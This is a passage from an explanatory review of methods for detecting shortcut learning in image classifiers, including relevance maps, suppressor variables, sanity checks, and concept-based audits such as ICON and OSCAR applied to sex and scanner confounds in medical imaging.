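If relevance on a watermark reveals a shortcut, that relevance should be much lower in a model that has not learned the shortcut. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this in *Feature salience* (February 2026). They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark near the top of the picture. In the second, half the dogs and half the cats had it, so the watermark was unrelated to the animal. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random initializations.

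The AUC shows which networks learned the shortcut:

| Training data | Test: watermark mostly on dogs | Test: watermark on half of each | Test: no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Watermark on half of each | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermark | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

Networks from the first version did well when the watermark was paired with dogs and much worse when it was not. Networks from the second version performed about the same on all three test sets, so they had learned to classify the animals with or without the watermark.

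The team then produced maps for every test picture with and without the watermark. They divided the average relevance of the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole picture, ignoring whether relevance was positive or negative. A result of 2 means a watermark pixel received twice as much relevance as an average pixel. They tested LRP with the epsilon rule and with the alpha-beta rule (α = 2, β = 1), along with three gradient-based methods. For comparison, they applied an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using the model.

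These are the averages for dog pictures with the watermark:

| Method | Trained with watermark mostly on dogs | Trained with watermark on half of each | Trained without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, epsilon rule | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 |
| Deconvolution | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 |
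| Edge detector | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

All five methods highlighted the watermark in every kind of network, and most strongly in networks that had never seen it during training. Without the watermark, the same area received about average relevance. Across all networks, the presence of a watermark explained 67% of the variation in the epsilon rule's results and 54% in the alpha-beta rule's. Whether the watermark had been a shortcut or equally common in both classes explained 3% for either rule. The team concluded that the maps mainly reflect how much a feature stands out in the picture (its salience), and called for a re-evaluation of earlier successes, including the horse case.

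The 3% figure understates how informative the maps are because it pools pictures with and without the watermark, and the large difference between those two groups outweighs every other effect. The published averages and standard errors suggest that, among dog pictures with the watermark, the training data would explain roughly 15 to 20% of the variation for the two LRP rules. An auditor can use this signal only by comparing the model with a similar one that has not learned the shortcut, because with a single model, a value of 1.65 looks just as suspicious as 1.84.

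The high values in the last column also partly reflect a real effect of the unfamiliar watermark on predictions, since networks trained without watermarks lost accuracy when watermarks appeared. The networks trained with the watermark on half of each class are a better test for false positives, and their maps still gave the watermark over one and a half times the average relevance.

### Dark marks and bright marks

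The team repeated the experiment with inverted pixel values, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The images contained the same information, and the networks learned the shortcut just as well. But with the epsilon rule, the watermark now lowered the relevance of its area, even in networks that relied on it. The alpha-beta rule still highlighted the watermark.

With a small ε, the epsilon rule comes close to multiplying each pixel by its gradient, so a pixel with a value near zero gets almost no relevance, however sensitive the model is to it. On an X-ray stored with white as the highest value, the rule would favour a bright side marker and could miss a black border that the model uses as a shortcut.

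A second experiment used 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles and made brightness the shortcut by darkening half the animal pictures and lightening half the vehicle pictures. The AUC fell from 0.968 to 0.643 when brightness no longer indicated the class, so the networks had learned the shortcut. The team stored brightness as a separate number for each pixel and measured its share of the relevance. With both LRP rules, this share was higher in bright pictures and lower in dark ones, but it differed little between networks that used the shortcut and networks that did not.

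*Feature salience* covers one type of network with standard settings and does not test the composite rules that Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommend. Ignoring the sign of the relevance also discards information, because a learned shortcut should count as evidence for "dog" in particular. Prominence can't be the whole explanation, since LRP did not highlight the horse watermark in the network of Lapuschkin and colleagues, even though the images contained it. But that watermark was a small line of text, while the one on the cat and dog images covered about 12% of the picture.

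### Pixels that cancel noise

A model may also use a feature that carries no information about the diagnosis. In the earlier example, one activation contained signal and noise, the other contained only noise, and the best classifier subtracted the second from the first. The same can happen with pixels. Suppose a pixel in the lung gets brighter with both disease and X-ray exposure, while a pixel in the corner records only the exposure. A good model subtracts the corner pixel's value from the lung pixel's value to remove the effect of exposure.

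In a bright X-ray of a sick patient, the lung pixel might have a value of 2 and the corner pixel a value of 1, for a score of 2 − 1 = 1. LRP's basic rule gives the lung pixel a relevance of 2 and the corner pixel −1. The corner pixel is just as bright in healthy patients, yet its relevance is half the size of the lung pixel's, ignoring sign. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

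*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that this undermines the inference from relevance to a shortcut. It cites proofs that LRP and most other popular attribution methods give importance to suppressors even in simple linear models. The method's arithmetic is correct, because the model does need the corner pixel, but it is a mistake to conclude that the pixel must be related to the label.

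Suppressors are probably common in medicine. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a model may use age to estimate the patient's normal blood pressure. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes a model that subtracts a sex-specific baseline from a disease marker. An auditor who saw high relevance for sex might conclude that the model used sex as a shortcut, when it was removing the influence of sex from the marker.

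A watermark can also be a suppressor. If it partly covers the dog, a network may use the part over the background to infer what the dog looks like underneath. The network could then become less accurate if forced to ignore the watermark. Suppressors can still cause harm, since a model that estimates exposure from the corner of an image may fail at a hospital whose software blackens the corners.

The training data help distinguish a shortcut from a feature that the model uses only to cancel noise. A shortcut must predict the label, so an auditor can count how often the watermark appears in each class. If it is equally common in both, it is not a shortcut on its own, even if the map highlights it. In the horse pictures, the watermark was far more common in one class. This check needs no explanation method, but someone must first identify the feature. It also cannot separate the two cases when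 a feature both predicts the label and cancels noise.

### Rules that lose the later layers

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found that several LRP rules have the same weakness as guided backpropagation: they barely depend on a network's later layers.

The cause is easiest to see in the rule that passes on only positive contributions (α = 1, β = 0). For example, a network might have two units in each layer, with every unit passing 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other unit in that layer. An explanation of class A starts with all the relevance on the first unit, and an explanation of class B starts with all of it on the second.

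| Layers passed | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 |

After three layers, the two explanations are almost identical. Each step mixes the relevance in positive proportions, which can only bring the two patterns closer. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long chain of such steps always ends in the same pattern. The later layers can change only its overall strength. In a real network, that pattern follows structures in the image, so the map can look convincing.

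They tested this on 200 photographs by explaining both the correct class and a random one. The two maps had a structural similarity close to 1 with the rules that have this weakness, and between 0.4 and 0.8 with the other methods. In another test, they replaced the relevance at the top of the network with random numbers, and most rules still produced nearly the same pattern below. The weakness affected the common setting α = 2, β = 1 as well as α = 1, β = 0, but not the basic rule. Setting α = 5, β = 4, as Eitel and colleagues did on brain scans, reduced the problem in the VGG-16 network, but much less in ResNet-50.

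Composite rules help only partly. In VGG-16, which has several fully connected layers, the later layers affected how strongly the composite map highlighted each broad region, but not the details within it. In ResNet-50, which has a single fully connected layer, the composite did not solve the problem.

### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that have led to similar criticisms of other methods. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so its maps should change. The second trains a network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

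Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests, while guided backpropagation maps hardly changed when the weights were random. Multiplying pixels by gradients produced scores whose signs became random almost at once, but the outline of a bird in the photograph remained visible because the pixel values shape the map even when the gradients are meaningless. The 2018 study did not run LRP. Its result applies to LRP's epsilon rule only because that rule is nearly the same as multiplying pixels by gradients.

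Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replied in defense of LRP, which several of them had helped to develop, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They first object that the test favors noisy maps. Two maps of pure noise have almost no similarity, so a method that produced only noise would score very well. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, which may partly explain why they do well.

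Their other objection is that randomising the top of a network leaves much of it intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no classifier on top of them can either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Units with large activations also tend to remain influential when the weights are randomised. Some networks have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When the team randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should stay similar too.

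They also compared the methods by blurring the 30 most highlighted regions of each photograph and measuring how far the score fell. The regions highlighted by several versions of LRP, and even by guided backpropagation, influenced the score more than those highlighted by the gradient methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that whether a method passes depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed the test on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label.

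Binder and colleagues accept that a map must change when the model's behaviour changes. They recommend randomisation as a yes-or-no test and reject it only as a way to rank methods that pass. Their reply does not explain why Sixt and colleagues found nearly identical maps for different classes. Nothing in the network is randomised when a different class is explained, so the similarity cannot be attributed to lower layers and skip connections that randomisation left intact.

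The results therefore bear on different rules:

| Rule | Does the map depend on the later layers? | Does it highlight a watermark that is not a shortcut? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Yes | Not tested |
| Epsilon | Probably, as it is close to the basic rule | Yes, if the watermark has high pixel values |
| α = 1, β = 0 | Hardly | Not tested |
| α = 2, β = 1 | Hardly | Yes |
| Composite | Partly in VGG-16, little in ResNet-50 | Not tested |

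The criticism about later layers does not apply to the horse watermark map, because the Fisher vector classifier has no long chain of layers. The COVID-19 maps are more vulnerable to it, because Bassi and Attux used the positive-only rule in a network that, like ResNet-50, has only one fully connected layer.

### Removing and inserting the artefact

An auditor can test the model directly by removing the artefact from images that have it, inserting it into images that don't, and recording how the score changes each time. The score is more informative than the predicted class because it can change a lot without changing the class.

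An audit needs to test both removing the watermark and adding it. Suppose a model answers "horse" whenever it detects either a horse or a watermark. Erasing the watermark from a horse picture doesn't change the answer, because the horse is still there, but pasting it onto a picture of a car does. An auditor who tried only removal would miss the model's reliance on the watermark.

The edits also need a comparison, such as the random patches that DeGrave and colleagues swapped as a control. In the horse case, the comparison was the neural network, which the same erasure barely affected. Repeating the edits on many images shows how often the artefact matters, but Lapuschkin and colleagues did not report this rate. The watermark appears in only a fifth of the horse pictures, so it cannot account for most of the older model's success. The maps in their study suggest that this model also relied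 on the hurdles at riding events.

Even a careful edit can give a misleading result. If a black rectangle covers a hospital tag, the model's output may change because of the rectangle rather than the missing tag. Filling the gap with a blurred copy looks more natural, but Binder and colleagues note that different fillings give different measurements. Retraining on edited images avoids the problem of unfamiliar shapes, but it tests a different model from the one being audited.

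Generative models can make more realistic edits, but they learn the same correlations as the model under audit. *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023) describes a generator whose synthetic X-rays of a disease also contained treatment devices such as catheters. If an auditor uses such a generator to remove the catheter, it may also remove signs of the disease, which will lower the score even if the model under audit doesn't rely on the catheter.

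Suppressors cause a different error. In the lung-and-corner example, blacking out the corner pixel raises the score from 1 to 2, so the test suggests that the corner is evidence against the disease. Changing the exposure of the whole X-ray alters both pixels equally and leaves the score at 1. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) raises the same problem for measures that judge a map by removing the highlighted pixels. An edit should therefore reproduce the artefact's full effect on a real image, including its effect on the pixels around and beneath it.

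An insertion test can also mistake a network's response to an unfamiliar watermark for reliance. It would have found an effect even in the cat and dog networks trained without watermarks, which had no opportunity to learn the shortcut. Their AUC fell on the test set with watermarks mostly on dogs. If they had learned the shortcut, it would have risen, because they would have scored watermarked pictures higher for "dog".

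## Sex, scanner settings and other attributes correlated with the diagnosis

An auditor can't remove a patient's sex from a chest X-ray the way they can erase a watermark from one picture and paste it into another, because sex affects anatomy across the whole image. Scanner settings can also affect every pixel. Doctors often can't see such attributes. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, three experienced radiologists judged the sex, age and race of patients from 480 chest X-rays, and a foundation model encoded this information beyond the radiologists' level.

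It is also hard to work out which features the models use. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, networks recognised race in chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99 even among patients of similar body-mass index, while body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55. Cajas and colleagues cite a study in which the identity of the scanner predicted hip fracture labels perfectly.

Auditors mostly check for these attributes by labeling each patient's sex or scanner and testing whether the model's activations or outputs vary with the label. The results are hard to interpret because the attributes are correlated with the diagnosis and with each other.

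### Why correlated concepts get high scores

A linear probe, like the classifier behind a CAV, predicts a concept from a weighted sum of a layer's activations. Suppose an auditing dataset contains 500 men, of whom 80% have the disease, and 500 women, of whom 20% have it. Suppose also that one layer of the model has a single unit, which is 1 for diseased patients and 0 for healthy ones. The layer contains no information about sex beyond the diagnosis, but a probe that predicts "man" whenever the unit is 1 is right 80% of the time. If the disease were equally common in both sexes, the same probe would be right 50% of the time. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) makes the general point that whether an attribute can be decoded depends on the evaluation dataset as well as on the model.

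Concept activation vectors have the same problem, although they use the gradient of the diagnosis score. In the example, the CAV for "man" points along the disease unit, the only direction that separates the two groups. Moving along it raises the disease score for every patient, so the TCAV score is 1. The comparison with random images does not reveal the error, because 1 is far from the 0.5 expected for a meaningless direction. A Pattern-CAV, the difference between the two groups' average activations, points in the same direction.

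Two concepts can also be confused. Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled with a second concept if it also gives higher values to images with that concept than to images without it. Its TCAV score then includes the effect of both concepts. Rane and colleagues describe an experiment on face photographs in which the CAVs for "beard" and "necktie" pointed in nearly the same direction. Moving a generative model along the "necktie" direction added moustaches.

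A probe can be accurate even if it partly detects things that usually accompany a concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 everyday objects without any examples of the object. For "horse", they trained an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. They then collected 50 horse-free pictures that this probe had wrongly classified as horses, and trained a second probe to separate those from other horse-free pictures. On new pictures, the second kind of probe recognised its object with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. The two probes for the same object also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). By comparison, the similarity between "sink" and "toilet" was 0.44. Much of an ordinary probe's accuracy therefore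 seems to come from things that accompany the object.

### How ICON divides up the variance

Rane and colleagues presented ICON decomposition in August 2026 as an alternative to testing one concept at a time. It measures how much a layer's activations vary between images and divides this variance among all the concepts on the auditor's list, the diagnosis, and an unexplained remainder.

The auditor arranges the data in two tables with one row per image. Table H has a column for each unit in the layer. Table C has a column for each concept and one for the diagnosis. ICON rescales every column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

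The first step is partial least squares, a statistical method for finding what two large tables have in common. It looks for a set of weights u for the units and a set of weights v for the concepts, each of length 1, that make the covariance of the two weighted sums as large as possible:

maximise cov(Hu, Cv).

The sum Cv is a blend of concepts, for example mostly sex with a little body-mass index, and Hu is the pattern of activations that varies with it. ICON then subtracts from each table the part that the table's own sum predicts, and searches the remainder for the next pair. It stops when a new pair accounts for less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables. The activation patterns are uncorrelated with one another, so their variances can be added.

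The concepts within a blend may still be correlated, so the second step has to divide up each pattern's variance. ICON ranks the concepts by their squared weights in the blend. It uses the top concept to predict the activation pattern, then adds the next concept, and so on down the list. Each concept receives credit only for the variance it explains beyond the concepts above it, which statisticians call a Type I, or sequential, sum of squares. The importance of concept k is

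Imp(k) = Σᵢ ‖γᵢ‖² · ΔSSᵢₖ / Var(H).

Here ΔSSᵢₖ is the variance that concept k adds for pattern i, and γᵢ measures how strongly each unit follows that pattern. The importances of all the concepts and the diagnosis, plus the unexplained share, add up to 1.

An invented example shows the effect of the ranking. Suppose sex and a scanner setting have a correlation of 0.6 in the auditing dataset, and the layer is the model's single output. A third feature, "Other", is missing from the list and uncorrelated with both. All variables have a variance of 1, and the example leaves out the diagnosis for simplicity.

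- Model A: output = 0.8 · sex + 0.6 · other
- Model B: output = 0.588 · sex + 0.294 · scanner + 0.6 · other

Model A ignores the scanner setting, but its output still has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 with that setting. Tested alone, the scanner setting therefore explains 0.48², or 23%, of the variance in the output. ICON ranks sex first because sex has the higher covariance with the output. Sex explains 64% of the variance, and adding the scanner setting explains no more.

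| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, tested alone | 64% | 58% |
| Scanner, tested alone | 23% | 42% |
| Sex, ICON | 64% | 58% |
| Scanner, ICON | 0% | 6% |
| Unexplained, ICON | 36% | 36% |

ICON correctly indicates that model A does not use the scanner. In model B, the scanner has half the weight of sex but is assigned only about a tenth as much variance, because ICON assigns all of their shared variance to sex. If model B weighted them equally, the variable ranked first would get 51% and the other 13%, and a chance difference between auditing datasets could reverse the order. Rane and colleagues present the ranking as a convention, since no calculation can determine which of two correlated variables the shared variance belongs to. The ranking is useful for finding the main shortcut, but it can hide a weaker one.

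The result also depends on which attributes the auditor lists. If the auditor left sex out when auditing model A, ICON would assign 23% to the scanner and leave 77% unexplained. The auditor could infer from the large remainder that something was missing, but the scanner would still be a false positive.

### Simulated images with known answers

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on simulated images of 64 by 64 pixels, in which sixteen variables set the position, colour and intensity of shapes. The outcome depended on one true signal and on two concepts that, like shortcuts, also affected the image. The auditing methods received 30 concepts at a time from a pool of 100. Only 15 of these 100 influenced the image, so the other 85 had a true importance of zero. Many of the 85 were still correlated with one of the 15.

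They trained 90 networks and computed the true importance of each variable as the share of a layer's variance that came from changing that variable. A method's error is half the sum of the absolute differences between true and estimated importance, so an error of 0.22 means that the method gave 22% of the total importance to the wrong variables.

| Layer | ICON | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
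| Two layers before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| One layer before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

When the correlation between the irrelevant concepts and the real ones rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance a linear probe assigned to the irrelevant ones grew 8- to 12-fold, while the importance ICON assigned to them hardly changed. ICON's error also levelled off at about 250 images, which matters because few medical datasets have detailed annotations.

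The comparison with probes and CAVs is somewhat unfair, as Rane and colleagues acknowledge. The true importance is a share of variance, which ICON estimates, whereas a probe measures how well a concept can be predicted. Partial R², the closest competitor, does measure variance. It fits one regression with all the concepts and measures how much worse the fit becomes when one of them is removed. It needed about 5,000 images to match ICON one layer before the output, but it was slightly more accurate at the output. Ordinary regression may therefore be enough for an auditor who only wants to know which attributes the final score follows.

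### Artefacts that the model never saw

Rane and colleagues next used ISIC 2019, the collection of skin-lesion photographs. They removed the 795 images with a real microscope lens artefact, then trained ten networks with an artificial one added to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images. They estimated how much each network relied on the artefact by comparing its balanced accuracy on test images with and without it. The difference rose from 0.2 percentage points when 10% of the melanoma images had the artefact to 7.0 when 90% did. At the output, the artefact's share of the variance that ICON could explain rose from about 0% to 43%.

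They then audited the clean network, which had never seen a lens, on nine datasets across which the correlation between the lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON assigned the lens less than 1% in the last two layers on every dataset. The linear probe's score rose with the correlation and reached 12% of the total for all concepts and diagnoses. The probe made the same error as in the example with men and women, because a network that recognises melanoma can be used to guess well which images have a lens.

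A timestamp produced similar errors. No training set contained it, but in the auditing datasets the team placed it on images that also had a lens. In a network that relied on the lens, ICON again assigned the timestamp less than 1%. The Pattern-CAV gave it about 9%, and the ordinary CAV's result ranged from 0.5% to 11% across the auditing datasets.

Rane and colleagues treat the true importance of an unseen artefact as zero. That is right for a learned shortcut, but an unfamiliar mark can still change predictions, as the watermark did in the cat and dog networks. In this experiment, ICON's 18 concepts and diagnoses also left about 80% or more of the variance in the hidden layers unexplained, and about 55% at the clean network's output. ICON assumes that activations vary in proportion to a concept, so the unexplained variance may include listed concepts that the network encodes nonlinearly.

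### Binge drinking and sex

Earlier research had found that adolescents' brain scans could predict binge drinking. Rane and colleagues looked for a similar signal in middle-aged and older participants of UK Biobank, a large British health study. They trained a network on scans from about 6,000 people who either binged at least weekly or never did. It classified 60.0% of the held-out participants correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

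ICON attributed about 40% of the variance in the final layer to sex, more than to any other concept. Binge drinking explained almost no additional variance once sex was accounted for. A linear probe also gave sex a high score, but it scored binge drinking and several health-related concepts highly too, so it was unclear whether the network had learned anything besides sex.

When the team retrained the network on a sample in which sex was unrelated to drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The correlation between sex and binge drinking in the first sample, about 0.23, also supports their conclusion. If both variables are split about evenly, guessing from sex alone would be right about 61.5% of the time, so the original network did no better than a good sex classifier would have. The retrained network's 3.3 percentage points above chance may still reflect a weak signal of drinking.

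### Brain age and scanner settings

The second brain model predicted a person's age and was off by 2.89 years on average. Researchers study the difference between predicted and actual age as a possible sign of disease, but that difference would be misleading if the prediction depended on scanner settings or income. At the network's output, ICON attributed about 77% of the variance to age and less than 1% to the other concepts it found, leaving about 22% unexplained. Some unexplained variance is expected because the network's prediction errors also vary, so the 22% is not by itself evidence that the network used an unlisted shortcut.

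The probe ranked many other concepts highly, with employment status right after age. To check which method was right, the team took the five highest-ranked concepts from each, eight distinct concepts in all, and ran two tests on them.

The first test compared two groups with the same age distribution. In one, the concept kept its natural correlation with age. In the other, the team selected participants so that the concept and age were uncorrelated. If the network used the concept as a proxy for age, its error should be larger in the second group. The second test measured whether the prediction was still associated with the concept after accounting for age and the other seven concepts, with a significance threshold of P < 0.0063.

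| Concept | ICON share | Probe score | Change in error (years) | P value of second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of scan | 0.4% | 0.001 | not possible | < 0.001 |
| Reaction time | 0.1% | 0.082 | +0.010 | < 0.001 |
| Alcohol use | 0.1% | 0.007 | −0.031 | < 0.001 |
| Scanner table position | 0.1% | 0.000 | −0.069 | 0.48 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.1% | 0.072 | +0.038 | 0.0065 |
| Household income | 0.0% | 0.072 | +0.024 | 0.011 |
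| Sex | 0.0% | 0.108 | −0.002 | 0.44 |
| Employment status | 0.0% | 0.360 | not possible | 0.15 |

None of the changes in error was significant. The second test detected a dependence on the three concepts that ICON had ranked highest after age, but on none of the concepts that only the probe had ranked highly. The agreement with ICON is slightly weaker than this suggests, because blood pressure missed the threshold by 0.0002 and the team could not run the first test for employment status. Still, the results do not support the probe's ranking of employment status as the most important concept.

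ICON can also follow a concept through the layers and through training. Early in training, when the network's error was still large, the concepts explained only a small share of the variance, and scanner position accounted for most of that share. By the end of training, scanner concepts remained only in the early layers, and age dominated the last two. An auditor who examined only an early layer would have seen scanner information that later layers discarded. Even when a concept explains much of the variance in an inner layer, later layers may not use it. ICON only measures correlations, and Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its findings with other tests.

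### Comparing maps with those of a sex classifier

Relevance maps could show where in an image a model finds its evidence, which concept methods don't. But a sex shortcut is hard to recognise in these maps by eye, because people don't know which regions to expect. To address this, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, trained a second network to recognise sex and compared its maps with those of a network for Alzheimer's disease. If the Alzheimer's network relies on sex, both sets of maps should highlight similar regions.

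They used the Grad-CAM attribution method to rank brain regions by average score. They then subtracted a baseline Alzheimer's network's ranking from those of the biased network and the sex classifier, and correlated the two differences. For networks biased by sex, the correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.85. However, subtracting the same baseline from two unrelated rankings makes the differences correlate. If all three rankings were independent and varied equally, the expected correlation would be about 0.5, so 0.59 is weak evidence that the biased network and the sex classifier rely on similar regions. In a permutation test that accounted for this, only three of the six results, which covered both sex and race, were significant.

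Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) handle the baseline differently in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, published in December 2025. Their method, OSCAR, compares three networks:

- TS, the test model that the auditor wants to check
- BA, a baseline with the same task, trained on data in which sex and the diagnosis are unrelated
- SA, a classifier that predicts sex, trained on the same images as the baseline

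An attribution method produces a map for each test image and network. OSCAR divides each map into regions, such as grid squares or areas of a brain atlas, and averages the scores within each region. It ranks the regions in each image, with 1 as the most important, and takes each region's median rank over all images. This gives one ranking per network, written R(TS), R(BA) and R(SA).

Next, OSCAR fits a straight line that predicts R(TS) from R(BA), does the same for R(SA), and keeps the prediction errors, or residuals:

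e(TS) = R(TS) − [a + b · R(BA)]

e(SA) = R(SA) − [c + d · R(BA)].

The correlation between e(TS) and e(SA) is called a partial correlation. It is high if the test model departs from the baseline in the same regions as the sex classifier. An invented chest X-ray with four regions shows the calculation:

| Region | R(BA) | R(TS) | R(SA) | e(TS) | e(SA) | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
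| Lower lungs | 1 | 2 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 5% |
| Upper lungs | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 45% |
| Chest wall | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | 1.8 | 45% |
| Corners | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 5% |

The direct correlation between R(TS) and R(SA) is 0.8, and the partial correlation is 1. The last column gives each region's contribution, which OSCAR displays as a map. The chest wall and the upper lungs contribute equally, because the test model and the sex classifier both rank the chest wall higher than the baseline predicts and the upper lungs lower. A bright region on this map can therefore be one that the test model ranks lower than the baseline predicts, so the auditor should check the signs of the residuals before calling it the location of the shortcut.

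### OSCAR on chest X-rays and brain scans

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on three deliberately biased tasks. The first was detecting pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays from CheXpert. The test model's training set contained 4,975 women with an effusion and 4,975 men without one, but only 25 images each of women without one and men with one. The second task used brain scans in which nearly all the Alzheimer's patients were men and nearly all the healthy people were women. The third used photographs of celebrities, with blond hair as the label and gender as the shortcut.

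The partial correlations were 0.90 to 0.92 for a ResNet50 on chest X-rays, 0.76 to 0.80 for an InceptionV3 (another convolutional network), 0.89 on brain scans and 0.85 to 0.97 on the photographs. The models relied on the shortcut, and on a balanced test set the ResNet50 for chest X-rays classified only 26% of images correctly in its worst combination of sex and diagnosis.

Achara and colleagues then added more of the rare combinations to the training data, up to 40% of the images. Accuracy in the worst group improved, and the partial correlation for chest X-rays fell towards zero. For the photographs it became negative, so the partial correlation does not simply measure how much a model relies on the attribute. They suggest that a negative value indicates a shortcut confined to certain regions, such as the lower face, while sex affects a chest X-ray more diffusely.

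Most of the experiments used Grad-CAM. Others used LRP, keeping only positive relevance in the last convolutional layer, or AttnLRP for a vision transformer. The correlations followed similar patterns across the methods, although LRP gave more stable results than Grad-CAM for one network and less stable ones for another.

OSCAR calculates P values by shuffling the regions, which ignores the tendency of neighbouring regions to have similar scores, especially in the coarse maps of a late layer. The P values may therefore be too small. A more informative test reduced the weight, in the models' calculations, of regions that OSCAR linked to the shortcut and increased the weight of those it linked to the task. For the ResNet50 on celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst group rose from 21% to 75%, while randomly rearranged weights left it at 21% on average. For chest X-rays, it rose only from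 26% to 30% in the ResNet50 and fell slightly in the InceptionV3. The evidence that OSCAR located the shortcut is therefore much stronger for gender in photographs of faces than for sex in chest X-rays.

### What each method can establish about sex

All these methods can test for reliance on a patient's sex, but they need different data and make different mistakes.

| Method | Needs, besides sex labels | Possible cause of a false positive | Possible cause of a missed shortcut |
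|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations | Sex correlates with the diagnosis | The layer encodes sex nonlinearly |
| ICON | Activations, other concepts, diagnosis | The concept that the model uses is not on the list | A stronger concept takes the shared variance |
| Removing sex from the embedding | Embeddings and diagnosis | Removal also erases signs of disease | Information about sex survives the removal |
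| OSCAR | A balanced training set, two more models, aligned images | Both models favour a region for different reasons | The baseline relies on the same shortcut |

The probe is the least useful method for an audit. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) found that probes could predict sex from the representations of three chest X-ray models with an AUC of 0.89 to 1.00. The probe's AUC was 0.924 in the ResNet50 that Achara and colleagues trained to rely on sex and 0.909 in the balanced baseline, so it hardly distinguished a model with a severe shortcut from one trained without the correlation.

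Removing information about sex from a model's embedding is a more direct test of whether the model uses it, but the predictions can stay the same even if the model relies on sex. Achara and colleagues removed the direction that a probe had found for sex, and the predictions barely changed, even in models that clearly relied on sex. One likely reason is that a probe's direction may differ from the direction in which sex changes the activations.

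Kim and colleagues removed sex from chest X-ray embeddings more thoroughly, also with almost no effect, but their result depends on the patients. Across all 24 attributes, how strongly an attribute was associated with a finding in their dataset explained 50.6% of the variation in how much removing the attribute lowered AUC. This is consistent with models exploiting whatever predicts the label, but correlated concepts would produce the same pattern even if the model used none of them directly. Sex could still be a strong shortcut in a hospital where it predicted the diagnosis better, as it did in the biased training set for OSCAR.

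Sharma separates some of these explanations by matching patients. For cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, removing age and sex lowered the AUC of classifiers built on three chest X-ray models. When Sharma paired each patient with a healthy person of similar age, removing age and sex still lowered the AUC by 0.002 to 0.008 more than removing shuffled age and sex labels did. This extra loss disappeared when the pairs also had the same sex, so Sharma attributes it to the classifiers using sex as a shortcut. This is plausible, but the test can only detect differences of about 0.005 or more, and some of the losses were smaller.

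A hospital that sees only a model's scores can still do a simpler check, which is to see whether the scores follow an attribute such as age among people without the disease. If they do, a link between the attribute and the disease can't be the reason, because nobody in the group has the disease. Sharma did this check for age on a glaucoma model built on retinal photographs. Fine-tuning the model on the PAPILA dataset left its AUC unchanged but nearly doubled the correlation between age and the glaucoma score in healthy eyes. The same check can compare healthy men with healthy women, though one group could also score higher because its normal anatomy resembles disease.

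Unequal accuracy between groups is weaker evidence of a shortcut. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* links the encoding of age, race and sex to gaps in performance. But when Kim and colleagues removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age, the three attributes most strongly associated with the findings, AUC fell by 0.026 and the gaps between men and women did not narrow. The average gap in AUC for race was 0.069, but removing race lowered AUC by only 0.0015. Kim and colleagues found that this gap varied with how common the findings were in each group, so it would probably be wrong to treat it as proof of a race shortcut.

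## Rulers, band-aids and lens borders in skin-cancer models

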